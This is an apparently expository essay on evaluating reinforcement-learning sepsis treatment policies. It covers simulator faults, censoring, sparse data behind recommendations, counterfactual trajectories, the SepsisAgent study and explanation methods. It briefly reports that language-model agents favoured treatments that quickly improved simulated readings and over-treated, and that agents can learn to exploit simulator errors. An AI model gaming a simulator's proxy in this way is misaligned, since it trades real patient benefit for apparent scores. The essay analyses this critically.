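To make a roll-out reproducible, the simulation log must include the model, starting state, treatments, random seed, exact policy, maximum length, software versions, and the code that turned hospital records into states. It should also record why each roll-out stopped, since reaching the maximum length is different from leaving intensive care. A published description cannot replace the code, because the two may differ. The AI Clinician's paper describes 48 measurements and records running from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after, but Ji and colleagues found that the released code used 47 measurements and a window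 from 28 hours before onset to 52 hours after. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* sets a good example by publishing its code and data, listing the software versions, and repeating each training run with 50 different seeds.

### A patient recovering from heart surgery

The rule for aggressive treatment identified the case of a woman who had just had coronary bypass surgery. She went to intensive care the same day, and about eight hours later her doctors started fluid and a vasopressor. At about 12 hours, imaging showed signs of fluid on her lungs. By 20 hours the doctors had stopped most of the support, and within the first day she was awake and breathing without a tube. They then gave her diuretics to remove the extra fluid, and she went home five days after surgery.

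The researchers started their roll-outs at hour 20, when the patient's state was mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white-cell count. Doctors treating patients in this state most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, although she already had too much fluid in her body and no clear need for blood-pressure support.

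The simulated courses were no more sensible. In two of the five, the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. Doctors would normally wean a patient off a vasopressor and monitor her first. Her blood pressure also hardly changed at the step after the dose, although these drugs work within half an hour. In one course she received a very large dose, 0.675 µg/kg/min, between hours 32 and 36, and her pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44.

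The state occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors gave the usual treatment 161 times and the recommended one six times, so the recommendation was based on only a handful of records.

| Treatment over four hours | Patients | Survived | Exact 95% interval for survival | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mL, no vasopressor | 161 | 148 (92%) | 87% to 96% | 84 |
| 848 mL, vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min | 6 | 6 (100%) | 54% to 100% | 100 |

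The rewards in the table ignore the discount. On these averages the large doses look better by 16 points, which would mean eight fewer deaths per 100 patients. The interval shows how little the six survivors can support that. Its lower end is the survival rate *p* at which six patients out of six would survive only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{6}=0.025,\qquad p=0.025^{1/6}\approx 0.54$$

The records are therefore compatible with anything from a treatment that saves everyone to one that kills 46% of patients. If the large doses made no difference and survival was 92% either way, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived. If one of the six had died, their survival rate would have been 83%, and the usual treatment would have looked better.

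The algorithm makes the problem worse by searching for the best-looking treatment. If a state has five rare treatments, each given to six patients and none any better than usual care, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 99%, and an algorithm that ignores sample size will tend to pick it. The AI Clinician's calculation is slightly less crude, because a Q-value averages over the states that the six patients entered next and so uses data from other patients in those states. But the six transitions still determine which states are included. With six patients, this treatment only just passed the developers' minimum of five.

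Even 600 survivors would not have been conclusive evidence, because doctors presumably had a reason for giving half a litre or more of fluid and a vasopressor to a patient with nearly normal readings. The interval does not account for how those patients differed from the rest.

### A patient with lung cancer

The rule for good predicted outcomes selected a man who had collapsed. Doctors found a large tumor in his right lung, with pneumonia behind it and a lot of fluid around the lung. They drained more than a litre, gave antibiotics, and began to reduce his vasopressor after 44 hours, but the tumor remained. Twelve days after the end of his recorded course, he, his family and his doctors agreed on comfort care only, and he died soon afterwards.

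In all five roll-outs the patient survived for 90 days. Two of the roll-outs ended after the first four hours and another after 12. The policy had recommended only modest doses of fluid and vasopressor, which could hardly have cured him, and the state contained nothing about his cancer. The developers would have to add the diagnosis to the state, since changing the dose cannot fix this fault. They might also have to change the reward, which counts only survival even when the patient's goal has become comfort.

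### From two patients to the whole dataset

Two strange cases could be flukes, so Ji and colleagues checked each suspicion against the rest of the records. To find out why simulated stays ended so early, they ran roll-outs under the clinicians' policy instead of the new one. Since both the simulated and real stays then followed doctors' usual treatment, their lengths should have been similar. Real stays mostly clustered around a typical length, apart from a large group that reached the 20-step limit, but simulated stays were most likely to end at the very beginning.

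Much of the problem came from the 20-step limit. If a patient was still in intensive care after 20 steps, or 80 hours, the developers' code cut off her record and moved her straight to "alive at day 90" or "dead by day 90". Statisticians call such a record *censored* because it stops before the event of interest. In the processed data, a censored patient seems to leave intensive care at step 20, however ill she is. The transition model does not account for how many steps have passed, so it spreads these artificial departures over the whole stay.

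Suppose that 100 patients each stay in one state for 20 steps and then leave. The data contain 2,000 steps and 100 departures, so the model gives every patient a 5% chance of leaving at each step, including the first. In the simulation, 23% of patients leave within five steps (20 hours), although no real patient left that early. Yet without a maximum length, the simulated stays would average 20 steps, the same as the recorded ones. Komorowski and colleagues defended their transition model by comparing averages, but Ji and colleagues point out that average length can hide this mismatch. Ji and colleagues attribute the early discharges only partly to censoring, and they did not measure its share by removing it and retraining the model.

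Among roll-outs that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on vasopressors and 31.2% with the patient on a large dose, compared with 4.9% and 2.6% of comparable real courses. Some of the gap arises because the policy uses more vasopressor than doctors did, but leaving intensive care on a large dose is implausible under any policy.

Even the 4.9% may be partly an artifact. The code recorded the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who came off the drug in the first half-hour and left three hours later appears to have left while receiving it. Censoring adds more such cases, since 10.3% of the survivors whose records the code cut off were on a vasopressor at the last step. The algorithm then found that vasopressors often preceded "discharge" and survival, and recommended more of them.

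The six-patient problem was also common. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment. On average, the recommended treatment appeared in 6.4 records per state, compared with 154.5 for the most common treatment. Usual care involved no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87, including a large dose in 49. These states account for 26.2% of all steps in the training data, so the fault would affect many patients.

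### Simulating treatments that doctors rarely gave

A transition model has to make predictions even where it has almost no data, and the developer's choice of how to fill those gaps can determine the result. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, studied ICU-Sepsis, a public simulator built from MIMIC-III. The simulator has 713 states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations, but only 2,238 have more than 20 records. For the rest, it normally assumes that a rare treatment works like the average of the well-documented treatments in the same state. An alternative setting assumes that the patient dies.

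A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78% under the averaging rule, about the same as the clinicians' policy. Under the death rule, the random policy's rate falls to 1% and the clinicians' to 42%. The recommendation for the heart-surgery patient would count as undocumented by ICU-Sepsis's standard, so her simulated course would depend on which rule the developer had chosen.

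Alif and colleagues suggest reporting both results as a range. The death rule gives the lowest survival consistent with the records. The averaging rule gives the highest, assuming that rare treatments are no better than common ones. They compared pairs of policies in which at least one used rare treatments. One policy was clearly better in only 6.6% of these comparisons without that assumption, and in 46.3% with it. A simulation log should therefore also record which rule was used for rare treatments, and a careful reviewer would rerun any surprising course under the other rule.

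Simulations can also be unreliable for common treatments. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models on 33,779 patients to predict changes in three measures of illness severity over the next 6 to 18 hours. They then replaced the real doses with zeros or with doses shuffled between cases. The prediction errors hardly changed, and models trained without the doses did about as well as those trained with them. The doses that doctors chose may have varied too little to make a measurable difference, or the models may have failed to learn the drugs' effects. Either way, roll-outs from such a model would look much the same under any policy. This may explain the weak response of the heart-surgery patient's blood pressure. Shuffling the doses is a quick test, and developers should run it before asking a clinician to review simulated courses.

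Clinicians' realism ratings can rule out a simulator that produces impossible readings, but a simulated course can look plausible and still show the wrong response to a drug. In *Organ-Agents* (2025), 15 critical care physicians judged most of the simulated courses clinically plausible. In *InterGenEHR+* (2026), four clinicians similarly rated simulated courses of patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, without knowing which model had produced each course.

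### Testing for too little treatment

Trajectory inspection's rule for aggressive treatment would miss a policy that withholds a drug from a patient who is getting worse. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, a paper at the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium in November 2026, addresses this kind of fault. When doctors and a family agree to stop life support, the records show a very sick patient whose vasopressor dose goes down, but often not the reason. A model that copies doctors may learn from these records to give less support to the sickest patients, which the paper calls *toxic mimicry*.

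The researchers tested the policy by editing patients' records. For each of 15 lactate levels, they set a patient's lactate to that level at all six time steps in the model's window, left everything else unchanged, and noted the new recommendation. Under sepsis guidelines, high lactate warrants stronger resuscitation, so the recommended treatment should increase as lactate rises. The researchers call these tests "counterfactual clinical audits", but they are simpler than a counterfactual trajectory because they involve no prediction of what happens to the patient.

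One of the two models tested imitates doctors and receives the patient's earlier doses as input. The other learns Q-values and does not receive earlier doses. As lactate rose, the imitator's treatment fell to about 15% below the starting level and then partly recovered, while the other model's treatment rose by about 10%. The imitator had scored better on conventional measures, matching doctors' doses more closely and having a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 against 63.4).

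Another test lowered the simulated patient's blood pressure, first alone and then with a faster heart rate and higher lactate. The model without access to earlier doses increased the vasopressor more steeply when all three got worse. The imitator responded about equally in both cases, and on MIMIC-IV it gave less vasopressor to the sicker version of the patient.

These results are a good reason to run such tests, but they do not establish the cause. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* had no labels for comfort care and did not retrain the imitator without the patients concerned. Its data preparation follows the AI Clinician's, which tries to exclude some of these patients by removing those who received a vasopressor, had it stopped by the end of the record, and died within 24 hours. That filter would have missed the man with lung cancer.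 The lactate test combines fluid and vasopressor into one number, so it cannot show which fell, although the abstract describes a fall in vasopressor. Both tests used a single trained version of each model.

The test is also easy to pass. The better model's perfect correlation of +1.00 between lactate and treatment means only that treatment increased with each rise in lactate. A policy that added one millilitre of fluid at each rise would get the same score.

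### Repairing the faults

The evidence for trajectory inspection comes mainly from a close reading of two patients' trajectories, which the researchers chose because they looked suspicious. These cases show that the faults exist, but not how many the method misses. Checks across the whole dataset show that the faults were common in the replica. The paper does not test whether a second clinician would have noticed the same problems, or whether inspection finds more than an experienced programmer would by checking the data.

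Ji and colleagues propose keeping the policy closer to what doctors do, handling censored records better, and adding missing information about surgery and other illnesses, but they did not build a repaired policy. One seemingly easy repair is to rank the heart-surgery patient's two treatments by the lower ends of their intervals, 54% and 87%. This would reverse the recommendation, but such a rule will nearly always favor existing practice. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* treats death, discharge and the end of its 14-day window as separate endings. It also compares real and simulated patients hour by hour, which should expose an excess of early discharges.

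Researchers have studied the length of the time step in most detail. Sun and Tang compared steps of one to eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, and converted doses between step lengths so that they could score every policy on the same test data. The scores can be read as estimated survival percentages, and the clinicians' score was 94.1.

The researchers' most stable policies used a fixed estimate of doctors' behavior, based on similar past patients. On data in one-hour steps, the one-, two- and eight-hour versions scored 95.8, 96.3 and 93.3. The four-hour version scored highest, at 97.6, but its effective sample size was 26, below the researchers' cutoff of 40. On data in four-hour steps, the one-, two- and four-hour policies all scored about 94.9. The pattern changed again when a neural network estimated doctors' behavior instead.

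Sun and Tang reasonably conclude that one- and two-hour steps worked best overall, but the advantage is small and most of the uncertainty intervals overlap. They scored the policies without simulating any patient courses, so we don't know whether shorter steps would stop the discharges of patients still on vasopressors.

A simulator that does not depend on the training records can show a policy's faults more clearly. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used 30 virtual diabetes patients from a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of some animal studies. Every model trained on four-hour steps controlled blood sugar worse than the policy that generated the training data. Retrospective evaluation on the same four-hour data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved. Roll-outs from a transition model trained on those data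 could easily have overestimated the results too.

In real insulin records, when intensive-care doctors raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, the median delay was 14 minutes. Processing the data into four-hour steps usually puts the reading and the response in the same step, which can make the high glucose look like a result of the insulin. The virtual trial is only indirect evidence about sepsis, because its patients were much simpler than real ones and its decision times were random.

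No trial has tested whether fixing the faults found by inspecting trajectories improves care. Trials are rare in this field. The diabetes study reviewed 50 papers on reinforcement learning from health records, published between 2016 and 2026, and 45 relied on retrospective evaluation alone.

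## Can a "what if" trajectory be believed?

A "what if" trajectory can be believed only in part, because it depends on an assumption that patient data cannot test. Suppose the woman with pneumonia receives treatment A at noon and is worse by 16:00, and her doctors want to know whether treatment B would have helped her. A roll-out under B would show only what tends to happen to patients like her. A counterfactual trajectory must also take into account that she got worse under A, which may mean that her heart is weak or her bacteria are resistant.

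### The Gumbel-max method

Most work on this problem builds on a method that Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. The method splits each step of a patient's course into the transition probabilities and a set of random terms. The random terms stand for everything that affects the next state but is missing from the current one. The next state is

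$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{j}\left\{\log P(S_{t+1}=j\mid s_t,a_t)+g_j\right\}$$

Each possible next state *j* has its own random term *g*, which is added to the log of that state's transition probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. The computer draws each *g* from a Gumbel distribution by taking a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log *u*). Each state then occurs with exactly its transition probability, so roll-outs made this way look the same as ordinary ones.

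To answer a "what if" question, the computer draws many sets of random terms and keeps only the sets that reproduce what really happened. It then puts the other treatment's probabilities into the formula with the same random terms and records which state the formula selects.

Suppose patients in the woman's state improve with probability 0.6 under A and 0.8 under B. One set of random terms might be 0.1 for improving and 1.0 for worsening. Under A, the total is log 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.41 for improving and log 0.4 + 1.0 = 0.08 for worsening. Worsening has the higher total, so she worsens, as she really did, and the computer keeps the set. Under B, the totals are −0.12 for improving and −0.61 for worsening, so she improves. A second set, −0.5 and 1.5, makes her worsen under both treatments. Over many kept sets, she improves under B half the time.

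With only two outcomes, the method amounts to ranking patients by luck. Of every 100 patients, the luckiest 60 improve under A, and the luckiest 80 improve under B. The woman got worse under A, so she is among the unluckiest 40, and B would have helped the luckiest 20 of those.

To simulate a whole course, the computer repeats this at every step, using random terms that fit what was recorded at that step. The counterfactual course is therefore identical to the real one until the treatments first differ, whereas ordinary roll-outs can depart from the real course immediately.

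### Different answers from the same data

The figure of 50% depends on the ranking. The table shows three ways in which 100 patients could respond to the two treatments.

| Assumption | Improve under both | Only under A | Only under B | Under neither | Chance that B would have helped someone who worsened under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Independent random terms for A and B | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 32 of 40 (80%) |
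| B helps everyone who worsens under A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 of 40 (100%) |

In every row, 60 patients improve under A and 80 under B. Records can show at most those two totals, because no patient receives both treatments at the same moment. Even a perfect randomized trial with a million patients could not show which row is true. Statisticians call such a quantity *non-identifiable*. The data alone allow any value from 50% to 100%. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for such ranges. Its main formulas would narrow this range to 50–80%, but only by adding assumptions. One is that if a patient could have had an outcome but didn't, that outcome is no more likely in the counterfactual course than in a roll-out.

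The second row gives the same 80% as a roll-out because, when the random terms are independent, what happened to her has no effect on the result. The first row is based on the assumption that B harms nobody who would have improved under A, which statisticians call *monotonicity*. That may be reasonable if B is the same antibiotic plus a second one. It is a poor assumption for fluid, since half a litre can save a patient with a strong heart but cause fluid to build up in the lungs of a patient with a weak one. A state like the invented state 412 includes both kinds of patient.

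With more than two outcomes, two causal models can fit the same probabilities perfectly and still disagree completely about what would have happened under another treatment. Oberst and Sontag describe a case with four possible next states, where one model predicts with certainty that the patient would have ended up in state 3 and the other is equally certain of state 4. If state 3 were discharge and state 4 were death, the records would support both answers equally well.

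Their method excludes some of these answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. The patient's outcome can change only to one that the new treatment makes more likely relative to the outcome that occurred. In the four-state case, the alternative treatment lowered the probability of state 3 from 0.30 to 0.25 and left the probability of the observed outcome at 0.25, so stability rules out state 3. The condition seems sensible, but no data can confirm it.

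Gumbel-max can also give odd results. Lally and colleagues built a small example in which a patient could have moved to a certain state but did not. The method then raised the probability of that state in the counterfactual course from 0.60 to 0.65.

### Ranges and searches

One response is to report a range. Lally and colleagues (2025) calculate the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of every transition, then choose the treatments with the best worst-case result. On a simulated sepsis problem, the ranges averaged 14 percentage points wide. Over 100 simulated courses, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for their method and −85 for treatments chosen with Gumbel-max. But when the original course had gone catastrophically wrong, neither method could reliably improve on it.

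These ranges assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but hospital records can only provide estimates. Suppose the 0.6 and 0.8 in the example came from 60 improvements among 100 patients on A and 40 among 50 on B. The 95% intervals are then about 50% to 70% for A and 66% to 90% for B. If the true figures were 70% and 66%, B might have helped none of the patients who worsened under A. Without added assumptions, the range for the woman then widens from 50–100% to 0–100%.

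Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) combine both kinds of uncertainty in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They look for the smallest set of treatment changes that would have led to a better result under every model compatible with the data. This matters in their sepsis example because changing one dose may prevent a bad outcome under the best estimate of the probabilities but fail to prevent it under another estimate that the records support equally well.

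*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with long counterfactual courses. As the imagined patient moves away from the real one, the real course becomes less informative about her. If the two patients have no possible next states in common, Gumbel-max falls back on the ordinary transition probabilities. From there on, the "what if" course is just a roll-out, though it looks no different on a chart. Kazemi and colleagues restrict the search to treatments that keep some connection with the real course. A chart could at least mark the step where that connection ends.

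Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the few decisions that would have made the most difference. Their algorithm searches for the best course that differs from the real one in at most *k* treatments. It works backwards from the last step and, for each state and number of changes still available, compares keeping the actual treatment with switching to the best alternative.

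They tried it on 73 patients who had received up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy for depression. The model had five levels of severity, and the treatments were 11 discussion themes. With three changes allowed, most patients would have done only slightly better, and about 20% would have improved by more than 3%. The predicted gain for one patient was 9.5%. Most of the suggested changes replaced work on the patient's thinking with planned activities, starting when the depression began to worsen. A psychologist from the original trial found this sensible, because work on thinking is hard for severely depressed patients.

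Her agreement is encouraging, but a search for the best alternative also tends to select alternatives that look better than they are because of the model's errors. The algorithm excluded any theme that no patient had received at a given severity, but it allowed themes that only one patient had received, which is the same problem as with the six surviving patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues also acknowledge that the usefulness of their results depends crucially on the Gumbel-max assumption.

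The method works only with a limited set of numbered states. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the search to continuous measurements such as blood pressure. It uses *bijective* causal models, in which each outcome of a given treatment in a given state corresponds to exactly one value of the random term. Every "what if" question then has a single answer, but only because the model rules out other answers by assumption.

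### Where the simulated patient comes from

A "what if" trajectory also inherits every fault of the simulator that produces it. Developers have three main kinds to choose from.

| Simulator | What researchers can check | How hidden confounding enters | How errors accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition table counted from records | Predictions under the treatments doctors gave | Doctors' unrecorded reasons look like drug effects | Each predicted state is the starting point for the next |
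| Physiological model | Its equations, by experiment; its predictions, against limits set by the records | Through values that developers fit to patient records | A wrong value for this patient distorts every later step |
| Learned world model | Predictions under the treatments doctors gave | As with the table, though the patient's history may capture some of the reasons | As with the table, and an agent trained in the simulator may learn to exploit its errors |

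Small errors add up quickly. If a simulator has a 95% chance of getting each four-hour step roughly right, and errors are independent, only 49% of its trajectories will be roughly right at all fourteen steps of an average stay.

Oberst and Sontag created a case where they knew the truth to show how a simulator learned from records can go wrong. They wrote a simple program to simulate sepsis and generated 1,000 patient courses under a good treatment policy. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy was much worse than the original, but importance sampling, roll-outs and counterfactual courses all made it look better.

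As in trajectory inspection, the counterfactual courses helped a reviewer find the fault even though the prediction was false. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five counterfactual courses ended in discharge. The model had no glucose readings, and it had learned that patients usually went home when treatment stopped and their other readings were normal. The reviewer could see the low glucose in the patient's chart.

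Physiological models, such as the glucose simulator behind the virtual diabetes trial, calculate a patient's response from equations for pressure, flow and chemistry. Researchers can test the glucose equations in experiments where they set the insulin dose themselves, which avoids confounding. Such experiments are much harder to do for sepsis, where a deliberately wrong dose could kill the patient.

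*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows that hospital records can prove a simulator wrong, but can't certify it as correct without strong assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounding. Suppose 70% of a group of patients received noradrenaline, and 90% of those had a safe blood pressure four hours later. Nobody knows how the other 30% would have responded to the drug. If everyone had received it, the share with a safe pressure would be between 63% (0.7 × 0.9), if none of the other patients had reached one, and 93% (63% + 30%), if all of them had. A simulator that predicts 50% is therefore wrong, however the doctors chose which patients to treat. The records can't show whether a prediction of 80% is right.

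If only 1% of the group had received the drug, the limits would be 0.9% and 99.9%, and almost any prediction would pass. The test is therefore weakest for rare treatments, where a new policy is most likely to be wrong.

Cornish and colleagues applied their version of this test, which handles whole courses of treatment, to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source whole-body simulator, using sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) reports that the errors the test found were mainly in salts, metabolism, acid balance and the skin. This does not show that Pulse predicts blood pressure accurately. Even a simulator that passed every test would only give the right spread of outcomes for a group. Its roll-outs would be good, but a counterfactual trajectory for one patient would still need an assumption like Gumbel-max.

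Physiology can also help a recommender without simulating any treatment. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) represents the circulation as a simple electrical circuit and uses it to estimate quantities that nobody measured, such as how much blood the heart pumps per beat. These estimates could be valuable because low blood pressure caused by a weak heart needs different treatment from low blood pressure caused by relaxed vessels. The model reconstructed patients' measured readings well, even when the researchers corrupted a quarter of the input data. That test cannot show whether the estimates of unmeasured quantities are right, since different combinations of flow and resistance can produce the same pressure.

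The policy from Nanayakkara and colleagues recommended vasopressors for nearly all patients close to death. Doctors gave these drugs only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers point out that families and doctors often decide to stop aggressive treatment, and that the data did not include those decisions. Equations for the heart and vessels do not correct for this omission.

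### SepsisAgent

A *clinical world model* is a neural network that learns from records how patients change under different treatments. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SepsisAgent by giving a small language model access to one. At each step, the agent proposes up to three combinations of fluid and vasopressor, gets a simulated result for each, and can try others before it prescribes.

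The researchers built the world model from 20,092 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. It uses four-hour steps, 42 measurements and a five-by-five grid of doses like the AI Clinician's. Unlike the AI Clinician, it uses the patient's whole course, not just the current state. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. This result is respectable, but it measures predictions under the treatment patients received. As Park and colleagues found with other models, a network can predict patients' courses fairly well while learning almost nothing about the doses' effects.

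The simulation record lists the patient's readings, the options the agent tried, the predicted readings for each, the agent's written reasoning and the final prescription. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the agent tested three fluid doses without a vasopressor for a 76-year-old man at admission.

| Reading | At admission | Low fluid | Medium fluid | Very high fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 69.8 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 82.6 |
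| Systolic / diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 108 / 59 | 113 / 61 | 105 / 39 | 118 / 63 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Urine in four hours (mL) | 600 | 56 | 1,719 | 679 |
| Platelets (thousand per µL) | 151 | 59 | 220 | 181 |

A clinician should not trust these numbers. No difference in fluid dose would make the platelet count fall by 60% in one case and rise by 46% in another within four hours. The pressures for the medium dose are also inconsistent. A reading of 105 over 39 normally means a mean pressure of about 61, which is low enough to need urgent help, but the mean given is 80.7, which is not.

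According to Wu and colleagues, the simulator returns the average of its predictions, but these values jump around too much for averages and look more like single random draws. If so, the differences the agent found between doses were partly due to chance. Reusing the same random terms for all three options, as Gumbel-max does, would have removed much of that chance variation. The world model also calculates how uncertain each prediction is, but the agent's results include no uncertainty ranges or counts of similar patients.

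The agent chose the very high dose because of the lower lactate and higher pressure. The next simulated readings included an impossible liver enzyme level of −10.7. At hour 48 the man's pressure was 86.5 and his lactate was normal, but the agent prescribed very high fluid again. His creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, had gone from 0.9 to 1.6 since hour 4. That meets a standard criterion for acute kidney injury, though the agent recorded no sign of one in its notes. The simulator then classified him as well enough to leave intensive care.

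Before training their own agent, the researchers gave the simulator to three existing language models, all now well behind the best available. The table shows each model's results alone, with the simulator, and with both the simulator and a summary of sepsis guidelines. The value is a doubly robust estimate. Overdosing means giving a very high vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

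| Model | Estimated value | Guideline adherence | Overdosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.1 → 7.6 → 7.3 | 81% → 84% → 94% | 2.2% → 2.9% → 1.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.2 → 4.1 → 4.5 | 96% → 94% → 95% | 2.6% → 2.6% → 1.2% |
| o3 | 8.3 → 8.8 → 9.5 | 91% → 92% → 97% | 1.6% → 1.7% → 0.2% |

The simulator alone raised the estimated value for two models, halved it for the third, and did not reduce overdosing in any of them. The direction of the effect depended on the scoring method, since weighted importance sampling showed a gain for all three models and a related estimator showed a loss for all three. Wu and colleagues found that the models tended to favor treatments that quickly improved the simulated readings, such as by raising blood pressure, and recommended too much treatment. The guidelines reduced overdosing, but the study did not test them without the simulator, so the simulator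 may have contributed nothing to that improvement.

Wu and colleagues first taught the agent to predict deaths and vasopressor use, then had it copy worked examples of how to use the simulator, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning inside the simulator. The trained agent scored 10.0, compared with 5.1 for the doctors. It followed the guidelines in 98% of its decisions and overdosed in 0.14%. In a separate review of 241 patient courses, it had overdosing failures in two (0.8%), while the three other models with the simulator had them in 7% to 10%.

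Training changed how the agent behaved, but these results don't show that it would help patients. The training penalized departures from the guidelines, so high adherence is expected. The overdosing measure includes only vasopressors, so it would not count the repeated large fluid doses in the published example. The value estimates are also hard to trust, because the untrained language model scored 7.8, well above the doctors, even though it broke the guidelines about four times as often. Wu and colleagues say the system is for research, not clinical decisions.

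### Checks for a displayed trajectory

A reader should first ask about *calibration*, which means that predicted risks match what happens. For example, about 80% of the patients predicted to have an 80% chance of survival should survive. The 80% ranking score of SepsisAgent's world model does not measure calibration, because halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged. Developers should check calibration separately at 4, 24 and 48 hours, since a model can be accurate after one 4-hour step and badly wrong after twelve. They can check it only for treatments that patients received.

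The display should therefore also show the support for every step, not just the first. If doctors chose each of three successive doses 5% of the time, independently, only two or three patients in a database of 20,000 would have received all three.

*Uncertainty bands* need a label that explains what they cover. In the example of the woman with pneumonia, 1,000 Gumbel-max draws would give a 50% chance of improvement, plus or minus about three points. That band reflects only the number of draws, not the uncertainty in the transition probabilities or the choice of causal model. The choice of causal model alone allows anything up to 100%. Training several models on different samples of patients, as Nanayakkara and colleagues did, shows some of the uncertainty in what the model has learned. Their models became less certain as patients deteriorated, which is when a doctor would most want a reliable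 prediction.

The simulated patient should respond to drugs as real patients do. A reviewer can test this by changing one dose, keeping the random terms fixed, and seeing which measurements change. More noradrenaline should raise blood pressure within the first step. More fluid should dilute the blood and, if anything, lower the platelet count. In SepsisAgent's example, however, the smallest dose of fluid produced the lowest count.

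## How can a single recommendation be explained?

Suppose it is 16:00, and the woman with pneumonia has a mean arterial pressure of 70 mmHg and a lactate of 2.2 mmol/L. The program recommends keeping her noradrenaline at its present level. It ranks lowering it by one level second and rates every other option much lower. Developers have five main ways to explain such advice. Each answers a different question, and a doctor can easily mistake it for the answer to another.

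### The gap between the best two treatments

The simplest explanation is the *Q-value gap*, the difference between the Q-values of the best and next-best treatments. Let keeping the drug have a value of 62 and lowering it a value of 60. If survival earns +100 and death −100, with no discounting and no other rewards, a survival probability *p* corresponds to

$$Q=100p-100(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{Q+100}{200}$$

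The program therefore predicts 81% survival if the doctors keep the dose and 80% if they lower it. If the screen shows both figures, the doctors can see that the program rates the two options almost equally, which they couldn't tell from the instruction alone.

Discounting makes the conversion less reliable. With the AI Clinician's factor of 0.99 per step, a treatment that led to the same survival three steps later would have a value of 60.2 instead of 62. Almost all of the gap could then come from 12 extra hours in intensive care, with no difference in deaths.

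Each Q-value assumes that doctors follow the policy from the next step onwards, so the gap between the best and second-best treatments covers only a single departure. Repeated departures can add up to a large loss even when each gap is small. If doctors accepted a treatment worth 5% less at each of fourteen steps, the value could fall in the worst case to 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, of the original. For this patient, predicted survival would then drop from 81% to 65%.

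*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) describes a recommender that lists all the treatments within a chosen margin of the best and leaves the choice to the doctor, who may know about side effects or the patient's wishes. To keep the losses from choosing less than the best treatment from adding up, the algorithm calculates each Q-value as if the doctor will pick the worst treatment on every later list.

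On sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a 5% margin gave more than one treatment in half of the states. Treatments with similar doses often appeared together, as one would hope, but the lists sometimes paired very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor with no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that both options led to similar outcomes. Confounding could produce the same result, since doctors give the highest doses to the patients most likely to die, so a doctor who sees the two options with nearly equal survival should not conclude that the choice is unimportant.

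The gap between the two treatments' values has no error margin of its own. For the heart-surgery patient, a 16-point advantage was based on six records, so the screen should show the number of records behind each treatment next to its value.

### Which measurements drove the choice?

*Feature importance* gives each measurement a share of the credit for an output. Many programs calculate it with *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the measurements. If *v(C)* is the output when the program knows only the measurements in the set *C*, the credit for measurement *i* out of *n* is

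$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

The computer reveals the measurements one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when it reveals measurement *i*.

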